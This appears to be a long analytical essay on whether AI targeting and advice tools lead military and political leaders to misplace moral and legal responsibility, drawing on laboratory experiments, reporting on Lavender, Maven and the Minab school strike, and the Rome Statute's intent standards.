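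Delegating also affected the person in charge. Commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, not significantly less than free agents did. But when they gave orders, they judged the gap between the agent's key press and the tone to be 477 milliseconds on average, almost the same as when they merely watched. Free agents judged it to be 437 milliseconds. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the commanders knew they ought to feel responsible, and said so, without quite feeling that they had caused what happened. A minister who orders a strike through a chain of command may be in the same position even when no AI is involved.

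Military life may also affect people's sense of agency. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran a similar experiment with civilian students and junior cadets. The students' time estimates showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The junior cadets' estimates hardly differed, because their sense of agency was weak even when they chose freely. In a second study, privates resembled the junior cadets, but senior cadets, who had nearly finished their training as officers, resembled the students.

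One explanation is that officer training restores a sense of agency that being at the bottom of a hierarchy weakens. Caspar and colleagues found that the junior cadets who left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which counts against the alternative explanation that cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out early. But the researchers did not follow the same people over the years, so the training explanation remains a guess. If it is right, experiments on junior cadets may not reliably predict how generals respond to a machine.

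### Following the advice

The effects on what people do are often much larger. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play drone operators in a fictional task and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which kind it was. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

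The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 people in the second did so in 67%. They changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often. Participants' accuracy fell from 72% before they heard from the robot to 54% after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

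This looks like blind obedience, but it was more reasonable than that. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. They had little confidence in their own memories, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Whenever the two disagree, she should conclude that the robot is right with a probability of

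(0.80 × 0.28) / (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) ≈ 0.61

so she should switch. Her mistake is to believe in the robot's ability without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues did not ask whether participants felt any less responsible for the missile.

Other details suggest that people hadn't stopped thinking. Participants who were surer of their first answer were more likely to stick to it. Participants were also less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians, so they were harder to persuade to attack than to hold back. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people gave way to a talking humanoid in 68% of disagreements and to a plain machine that showed its advice in a text box in 65%. That gap should have been bigger if people defer to advice because it seems to come from someone like themselves, as those who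 worry about chatbots suppose.

Unlike Holbrook and colleagues, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) included a human adviser for comparison in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence, check targets and assess threats. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million.

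After the cadets had made a first choice, the assistant advised them to minimise the total number of deaths. Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Both shares are a little under half, so the researchers detected no special effect of the robot. But with so few cadets, they could have missed a large difference. The figures are compatible with the robot swaying a share of cadets anywhere from about 25 percentage points lower than the human did to about 27 points higher.

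The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers the first time changed them again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answers. By the end, a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the beginning, and only one was less so. No group answered three times without advice, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from the assistant. Some cadets may have changed their answers just because someone had asked them again.

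The cadets' written explanations bear more directly on Erskine's argument. Statements that a cadet was just following the assistant never made up more than 8% of the answers. Several cadets denied that the robot understood morality at all, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet as a group, the cadets advised by a robot changed their minds about as much as those advised by a human. Apparently the advice could influence people by drawing their attention to a consideration, such as the total number of dead, even if they did not think of the robot as a moral agent. Tossell and colleagues did not measure how responsible the cadets felt, so their experiment supports the claim that machines influence moral choices but does not show whether cadets misplace responsibility.

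Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, also found that moral advice had comparable influence whether it came from an AI or a human. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, but advice to save the greatest number had little effect. The second result is surprising because half of the cadets changed their choices when told to save the greatest number. Perhaps soldiers expect to weigh lives in war, or perhaps the cadets were more influenced by an assistant they had worked with for months.

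Military training may make people less easily swayed by advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, the cadets received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They switched in 14% of these cases. In an earlier survey with the same task, 702 members of the public of similar age and education switched in 23%.

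The cadets did not switch significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. They paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, and switched nearly twice as often when it had been through extensive testing as when it was still in training, which is roughly what a sensible officer should do. Kahn and colleagues suggest that education about AI may explain how the cadets responded, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, little better than guessing, so they had more reason to listen to advice. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

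None of this makes professionals immune, and older aviation research found that working in a team doesn't protect people either. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported that two-person crews in a simulated flying task were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed to flag, and as likely to follow automated instructions that their other instruments contradicted. This is about the closest the experiments come to the cabinet, where each of twelve ministers might assume that somebody else has checked the forecast.

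Professionals also sometimes trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

### From feeling to action

Erskine's fourth premise holds only if people who feel less responsible use more force, and the laboratory evidence for that link is thin. In the Belgian pilot, the cadets felt less responsible as the help increased, but they did not attack significantly more often. Results from the experiments with electric shocks are mixed. In the first, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they delivered as free agents, about 32 out of 60 against 29. In the second, they ordered fewer, 31 against 36. If a weaker sense of agency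 reliably made people crueller, participants should have chosen more shocks as commanders in both experiments.

The best evidence for a link comes from choices about money, where people let an AI take part in the decision itself. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and could involve an AI. Those who did gave away less, and people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were more likely to involve it. This is what one would expect if people use machines to avoid responsibility. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, and those who already meant to be selfish may have been more likely to do so.

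A more worrying result is that people who generally cared more about others were more likely to bring in the AI, presumably because they would have felt worse about being openly selfish. If leaders behave the same way, those with qualms about a war might be the most tempted to use a machine's advice as an excuse, since leaders without qualms don't need one, at least in private.

Feeling responsible also may not be enough to make people act responsibly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of drivers in self-driving cars. Most said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. Drivers who trusted the car more paid less attention to the road. A minister could likewise sincerely accept responsibility for a decision to go to war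 without having read the intelligence.

### From cadets to cabinets

Most participants in these experiments were students, cadets or online survey respondents. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied people closer to those who advise on wars. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. He used a conjoint experiment, in which the officers judged imaginary AI systems whose nine features varied at random, to measure how much each feature affected their willingness to work with an AI (Brookings, *Trust but verify*).

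The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control over it, and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko concludes that officers don't defer to machines uncritically, contrary to what some scholars have claimed.

That is somewhat reassuring, but it only shows what officers say about hypothetical systems. Many of the people who deferred to Holbrook's random robot might also have said beforehand that they would trust only a well-tested one. And Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which is different from how responsible an officer feels for using it.

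In the simulations, nobody died and nobody had to defend a decision afterwards. This could bias the results in either direction. A prime minister who knows that a wrong decision will kill people, and that an inquiry will investigate it, has much stronger reasons to question the machine than a cadet with a few seconds to press a key. She also has a much stronger motive to blame something else. The cadets had little to gain from feeling less responsible, so experiments like these may badly underestimate how far people misplace responsibility when it suits them.

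Another difference is how long people use the assistant. The cadets used one for three months, far longer than participants in the other experiments, but nobody measured how responsible they felt. People might take years to form a habit of deferring to a tool, or they might learn its weaknesses in that time and grow more sceptical.

None of these experiments involved a body that decides whether a country goes to war, such as a cabinet or a national security council. These bodies have rules, rivalries, lawyers and records of who said what. No experiment has yet reproduced the position of a minister who has used a forecasting tool every week for five years, has hardly ever seen it fail, and will have to face parliament if it fails now.

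## What has happened where armed forces used these tools?

The most public evidence about AI tools that help armed forces choose targets comes from two recent wars, Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Officials in both countries say people made the decisions to strike. But Israeli officers have described their part as little more than approving a machine's list. Some American staff reportedly relied on software to catch errors that its maker says it had no responsibility to find.

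Civilian deaths alone don't show that anyone misplaced responsibility. Armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI, and someone can kill through carelessness while knowing that the fault is hers. The more relevant questions are whether anyone said or implied that the machine was responsible, whether the people reviewing its output used their judgement, and whether the same failure would have been likely without the machine.

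### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender reportedly rates people as suspected militants. The Israeli army has talked fairly openly about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that during the 2021 war a machine produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. In November 2023 the army wrote on its website that the Gospel gives a recommendation to a human analyst, and that the goal is a "complete match" between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. That is a strange goal for a check, because constant agreement could mean either that the machine is excellent or that the analyst has stopped looking.

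Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to his article *Lavender* (2024), the software used mass surveillance to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

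The officers said that the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that the software had identified about 90% of them correctly. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were not militants. The mistakes reportedly included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. It is not publicly known how many people on the list the army attacked. The 90% figure also depended on who counted as a militant, and one source complained that the developers had used the term loosely when they trained the system.

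Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But this check would miss nearly all the errors described above, because a police officer or a militant's cousin is usually a man too. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

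One officer told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The first denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The Guardian later reported that he had described using "data science magic powder" to find unknown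 members of armed groups from the known ones. Like the army, he said that people made the decisions.

Nobody in this account says outright that Lavender was to blame for a death. The officer who called himself a stamp may have been criticising the procedure, which would mean he knew what a proper review should have involved. "The machine did it coldly" is closer to misplaced responsibility, because the speaker treats the machine as the one who acted and says this was a relief, much as Cummings's idea of a moral buffer would predict. But "it" might mean only the selection of names. It is unclear from Abraham's article whether the officer thought the software bore any of the blame.

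If the officers described the review accurately, it did not amount to judging whether each person was a militant. People made the important judgements earlier, when they decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable and how many civilians could die along with each target. Two of the officers said the limit for a junior militant was at one point 15 or 20 civilians. Setting these rules did not require AI, and the people responsible for them ranked well above the person who had 20 seconds to check a name.

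Without automation, the army would nevertheless have been much less likely to kill wrongly listed men. Abraham's sources said the army had once reserved this kind of individual targeting for senior commanders, and needed time to verify each one. It could hardly have compiled tens of thousands of names by hand within weeks. Heavy bombing and a high tolerance for civilian deaths could still have caused terrible, though different, losses.

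The Israeli army had apparently published no inquiry into Lavender by the end of 2025. In September 2025 Microsoft, a supplier, disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press reports that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. That review concerned surveillance, so it did not establish how much thought officers had given to the names on Lavender's list.

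### Maven in the war with Iran

The evidence about the American system, Maven, is better in some ways, because Palantir and the Pentagon have demonstrated the system in public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how Maven combines intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite footage, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

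Language models were added later. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly used Claude, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language. The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic didn't end this use immediately, because President Trump's order gave federal agencies six months to drop Claude. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Claude scanned and summarised documents, while Maven itself could suggest targets and help users rank them.

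Reports conflict over whether Claude itself suggested targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. These accounts may be closer than they look, since pointing a hurried officer to a place of interest is part of proposing a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in the strike on a school in Minab, the war's worst known mistake.

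American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported nearly all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

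CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but its evidence comes from exercises and product demonstrations, which measured speed and staffing. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), disagrees. He says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target, so "mistakes will be made". He also thinks that leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning. By July, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that most of the target list was exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

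### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission said at least 156 people were killed, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

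The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. A Reuters investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a colourful website and had been visible online for years.

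American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

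There were also warnings that the intelligence was old. These alerts were built into the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, and they called for someone to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the alerts, and two said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

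Before the strike on the Iranian school in Minab, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which drew on officials involved in the unreleased internal inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation.

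The physical evidence and the American military's early assessment both point to an American missile. The UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building, while CBS News reported a preliminary American view that nobody meant to hit a school. Both can be true, because the people who aimed at the building may have thought it was part of the base. The account of the ignored warnings, like most of what the public knows about the inquiry, comes from unnamed sources.

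### Whether an AI tool played a part

According to the first detailed reporting on AI's role, AI was largely not to blame. Albergotti's sources said in March that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. They would have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures only if they noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. If this account is right, using more AI might have kept the school from being hit.

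Bloomberg's sources later listed overreliance on AI as one cause, together with the old intelligence and the staff cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. That could be true even if Albergotti's sources were right, because software that draws on a faulty list will recommend what is on it.

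Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir and the military made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The changes suggest that the check some staff had counted on was missing in February, although adding a safeguard after an accident isn't an admission of fault.

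Their mistaken expectation is the closest thing in the Iran case to what Erskine describes. If the report is right, people left a required check to a tool that was not doing it. But they could have made this mistake without thinking of Maven as a moral agent, just as someone can trust a faulty calculator without thinking of it as one. There is no public record of how these officers saw their own responsibility that week.

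CNN's reporting suggests almost the opposite failure. If commanders bypassed on-screen warnings, they overruled the software when they should have heeded the warnings. Both reports could be accurate. The warnings may have been general notices about the age of the data, which the commanders saw and dismissed, while staff later in the process expected Maven to catch anything serious. In that case, each group could have assumed the other check would work.

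### Did anyone really review the target?

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Defense One describes a process in which specialists match targets with weapons and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike. It argues that Maven moved targets through this process faster than people could validate the steps. An optional stage called target vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the Minab target.

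The commanders who bypassed the warnings made a judgement, though probably a terrible one, that speed was worth the risk of acting on old information. By contrast, the officer at the end of the process with Lavender reportedly had almost nothing to base a judgement on. But in Minab, nobody appears to have made a judgement about the building itself, or to have asked, shortly before the missile was launched, what was inside it.

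Witnesses told the US Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports their concern, regardless of Maven's role, because the approval there seems to have been based on an old database entry.

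### Who said the machine was responsible?

Critics and headline writers blamed AI more readily than officials did. Albergotti describes a rush to blame AI in the days after the strike. According to the newsletter's September headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article below it lists three causes and makes clear that the findings were unpublished. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, objected to this tendency in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). People outside the chain of command can also misplace responsibility, which makes it easier for those inside to avoid it.

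American officials, by contrast, have mostly stressed that Maven doesn't independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision in Minab. According to Dataconomy, a Palantir executive told the BBC that responsibility was "not our role" and lay with the military organisation using the system. These statements are consistent with Erskine's view of where responsibility belongs. But they don't identify an individual commander, and the Pentagon has named none as responsible for Minab.

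Leaders can evidently avoid responsibility for a strike without blaming AI. On 7 March, President Trump said that the strike was "done by Iran" (ProPublica). In the summer he told reporters, "I don't think it was us," and doubted that anyone would ever work out whose fault it was, because missiles had been "flying all over the place" (AP, 2026). He later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. He mentioned AI only to suggest that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

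### Who has answered for it

Cohen's sources say CENTCOM knew within a week, from the first two stages of its damage assessment, that the missile was probably American. The third stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official said a separate investigation had replaced it. A general from outside CENTCOM led that investigation and reportedly delivered a report in April, which CENTCOM then held.

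In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He has also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is about as close as anyone in command has come to a public admission. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

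The Pentagon has therefore neither publicly blamed anyone nor given the explanation that accountability requires even when nobody is to blame. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but whether any individual could be convicted of one is a separate legal question.

Cohen's article suggests one reason for the silence. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency found that, contrary to Trump's claim, American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The finding became public, the White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders didn't want that to happen again after Minab. With or without AI, officials who saw this may conclude that an honest review is more dangerous to their careers than a bad strike.

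The American military may also be getting worse at learning from such mistakes, which is what Erskine and Davis mean by institutional atrophy. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He is right that checking is the way to prevent the next strike on a school, but who decides also matters, because people who think the decision was theirs have more reason to check.

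### Would it have happened without AI?

Something very similar happened in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had located a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address and the military's databases still showed the embassy at its old one. Within a year, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Crootof mentions two later mistaken strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

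The outdated entry, the unconnected note and the staff cuts had nothing to do with AI either, so the mistake about the school was already in the files. The stronger case against Maven concerns the number of targets. If, for illustration, one entry in 500 in the target database were a civilian building that nobody had recognized as civilian, a force that struck 100 targets on the first day would have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one such building, and a force that struck 1,000 would have about an 86% chance. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for American intelligence, so a shorter list might also have left out Minab.

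The failure could have happened without AI, but it would probably have been less likely that day. Maven made it possible to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but people chose to do it, with old data and hardly anyone assigned to look for schools.

### Advice to presidents and prime ministers

Both cases concern decisions made during a war. Much less is public about whether AI has advised leaders on starting one. Reporters have described in some detail how Maven helped American forces fight Iran, but those accounts don't show whether any model's forecast influenced Trump's decision to attack. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions", but he was talking about running the campaign, and "leaders" could mean anyone from a colonel to a president.

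In spring 2026, during the war, the American military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began making plans in response. Someone had used AI to produce the report, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An operation against the ship could have led to a far larger crisis than the one already under way.

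Leaders have said little about their own use of AI, and what they have said concerns matters other than the use of force. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and his office added that he didn't share sensitive information with them. Nobody would expect a government to publish what it asked a model before an attack. A leader may not know whether a model was involved either, because an intelligence assessment can pass through several offices before it reaches him. Unless each office records what a model contributed, he could act on a model's advice while believing that it came from his analysts.

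## Who is liable in law for an attack that a machine recommended?

The International Criminal Court tries only people, so nobody can pass criminal liability to a machine. But a person who approves a bad recommendation often commits no crime either, because the main war crimes require intent or knowledge, and carelessness doesn't meet that standard. An officer can therefore break the law on the conduct of war and deserve serious blame without being guilty of anything the court could punish.

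Suppose a decision-support tool lists a man as a suspected fighter. A colonel designed the review of the list and decided that 20 seconds per name was enough. The analyst doing the review knows that about one name in ten is wrong. He spends 20 seconds making sure that the target is a man and approves the name. That night an aircraft bombs the man's house, killing him, his wife and their two children. He was a baker who had nothing to do with any armed group. The analyst and the colonel are imaginary, but the case resembles what officers have said about Lavender.

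### What states agreed in 2019

In November 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful arms, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons systems, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2019). Another, close to Erskine's advice, is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. Israel and the United States took part in the meeting.

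The principles don't bind anyone. States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and according to the Arms Control Association, the states could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument. Human Rights Watch describes the principles as merely a guide for the states' own discussions. It campaigns against these weapons and wants a treaty, so it has a reason to play the principles down, but their wording supports its reading.

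The principle on accountability also refers to "weapons systems", which may not include a program that only recommends targets. This matters less than it seems, because the principle mostly restates existing law. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, thought the principle was useful to affirm but said people should arguably take it for granted. It noted that some opponents of autonomous weapons get this wrong when they complain that such weapons could not apply the rules on proportionality. Those rules tell people what to do, and no weapon has ever applied them.

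A bigger weakness is that the principle doesn't specify which human is responsible or how much control that person must have. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, a campaign group's account of the negotiations, records that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to all references to human control. Governments evidently found it easier to agree that some human stays responsible than to agree on what that human must be able to do.

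### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards this duty as customary law, which binds all states. Many governments take "feasible" to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

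The analyst decided on the attack if his approval was enough to launch it, and he helped to plan it if somebody else still had to approve it. He checked only that the baker was a man, when he could have opened the intelligence behind the score or asked for a second source. If he had 20 seconds only because the colonel wanted to get through the list, more checking was feasible and his review fell short of the duty. During a rocket attack, though, 20 seconds might be all that anyone could spare.

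The colonel's timetable can't determine what was feasible. If it could, an army could escape the duty by understaffing the review. The duty also applied to the colonel, because he too planned these attacks, and he had far more power to fulfil it.

Under the same protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. The protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough, and soldiers could hardly fight if any doubt at all counted. The 10% doubt, which might seem tolerable in war, was the average for the whole list before anyone had looked at the evidence on each man. A proper check would have left much less doubt about most of the names and much more about a few, probably including the baker.

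A failure to verify is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute. The army can discipline the analyst for it, and his state may be legally responsible for it. To convict him at the ICC, a prosecutor would have to prove a crime such as intentionally attacking civilians, including his state of mind.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows a circumstance only if he is aware that it exists. The analyst meant to approve the strike, but he thought the baker was probably a fighter. Because he didn't mean to kill a civilian and wasn't aware that the baker was one, he is not guilty on the usual reading of article 30.

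Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, finds a gap in criminal responsibility both when an algorithm carries out the attack and when a human relies on an algorithm, because nobody in either case has the state of mind that the crime requires. Human approval therefore matters less in criminal law than in moral philosophy. Approving an attack makes it the person's own act, but the act isn't a crime without the required state of mind.

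The analyst is more likely to be convicted if recklessness is enough. A reckless person sees a risk and takes it without good reason, whereas a negligent person fails to see a risk that he should have seen. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence could not. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, wants the ICC to accept some forms of risk-taking as enough for guilt too, according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), a summary of one of her articles.

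The text of the Rome Statute makes that difficult. Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Article 30 does not mention recklessness, and in a 2008 decision in the Katanga case, ICC judges required direct intent for attacks on civilians. The strict reading is probably right for the ICC, but a national court that applies customary law might reach a different result. National courts matter because Israel, Iran and the United States have not joined the ICC, although the court can still try people for crimes committed on a member's territory.

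Even a court that accepted recklessness would have to decide whether the risk was unjustified. Soldiers often have to shoot with less than 90% certainty, so the court would ask what else the analyst could have checked and what he would have lost by checking, much the same questions as under article 57. The baker was asleep and threatened nobody, so the case against the analyst would be fairly strong. It would be weaker under *dolus eventualis*, a related standard in some legal systems, because the Asser Institute defines it as awareness of the likely outcome, and a one-in-ten chance isn't likely.

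Bo herself warned in the 2021 article that even these lower standards would often not be met, because working with AI changes what people perceive. Our analyst is easier to convict than most because somebody had told him the error rate. An army could protect its analysts from a charge of recklessness by never telling them the error rate. That would be perverse, although whoever withheld the figure would be more exposed to liability.

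### One name and many names

The argument changes if the analyst approves a long list. With one name, the chance of a mistake is 10%. With 44 names, if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

and at 20 seconds each he would reach that point in under 15 minutes. He is then practically certain that he has approved an attack on a civilian, though he can't know which attack it is. A prosecutor could argue that this meets article 30 with no appeal to recklessness, because he was aware of what would happen in the ordinary course of events.

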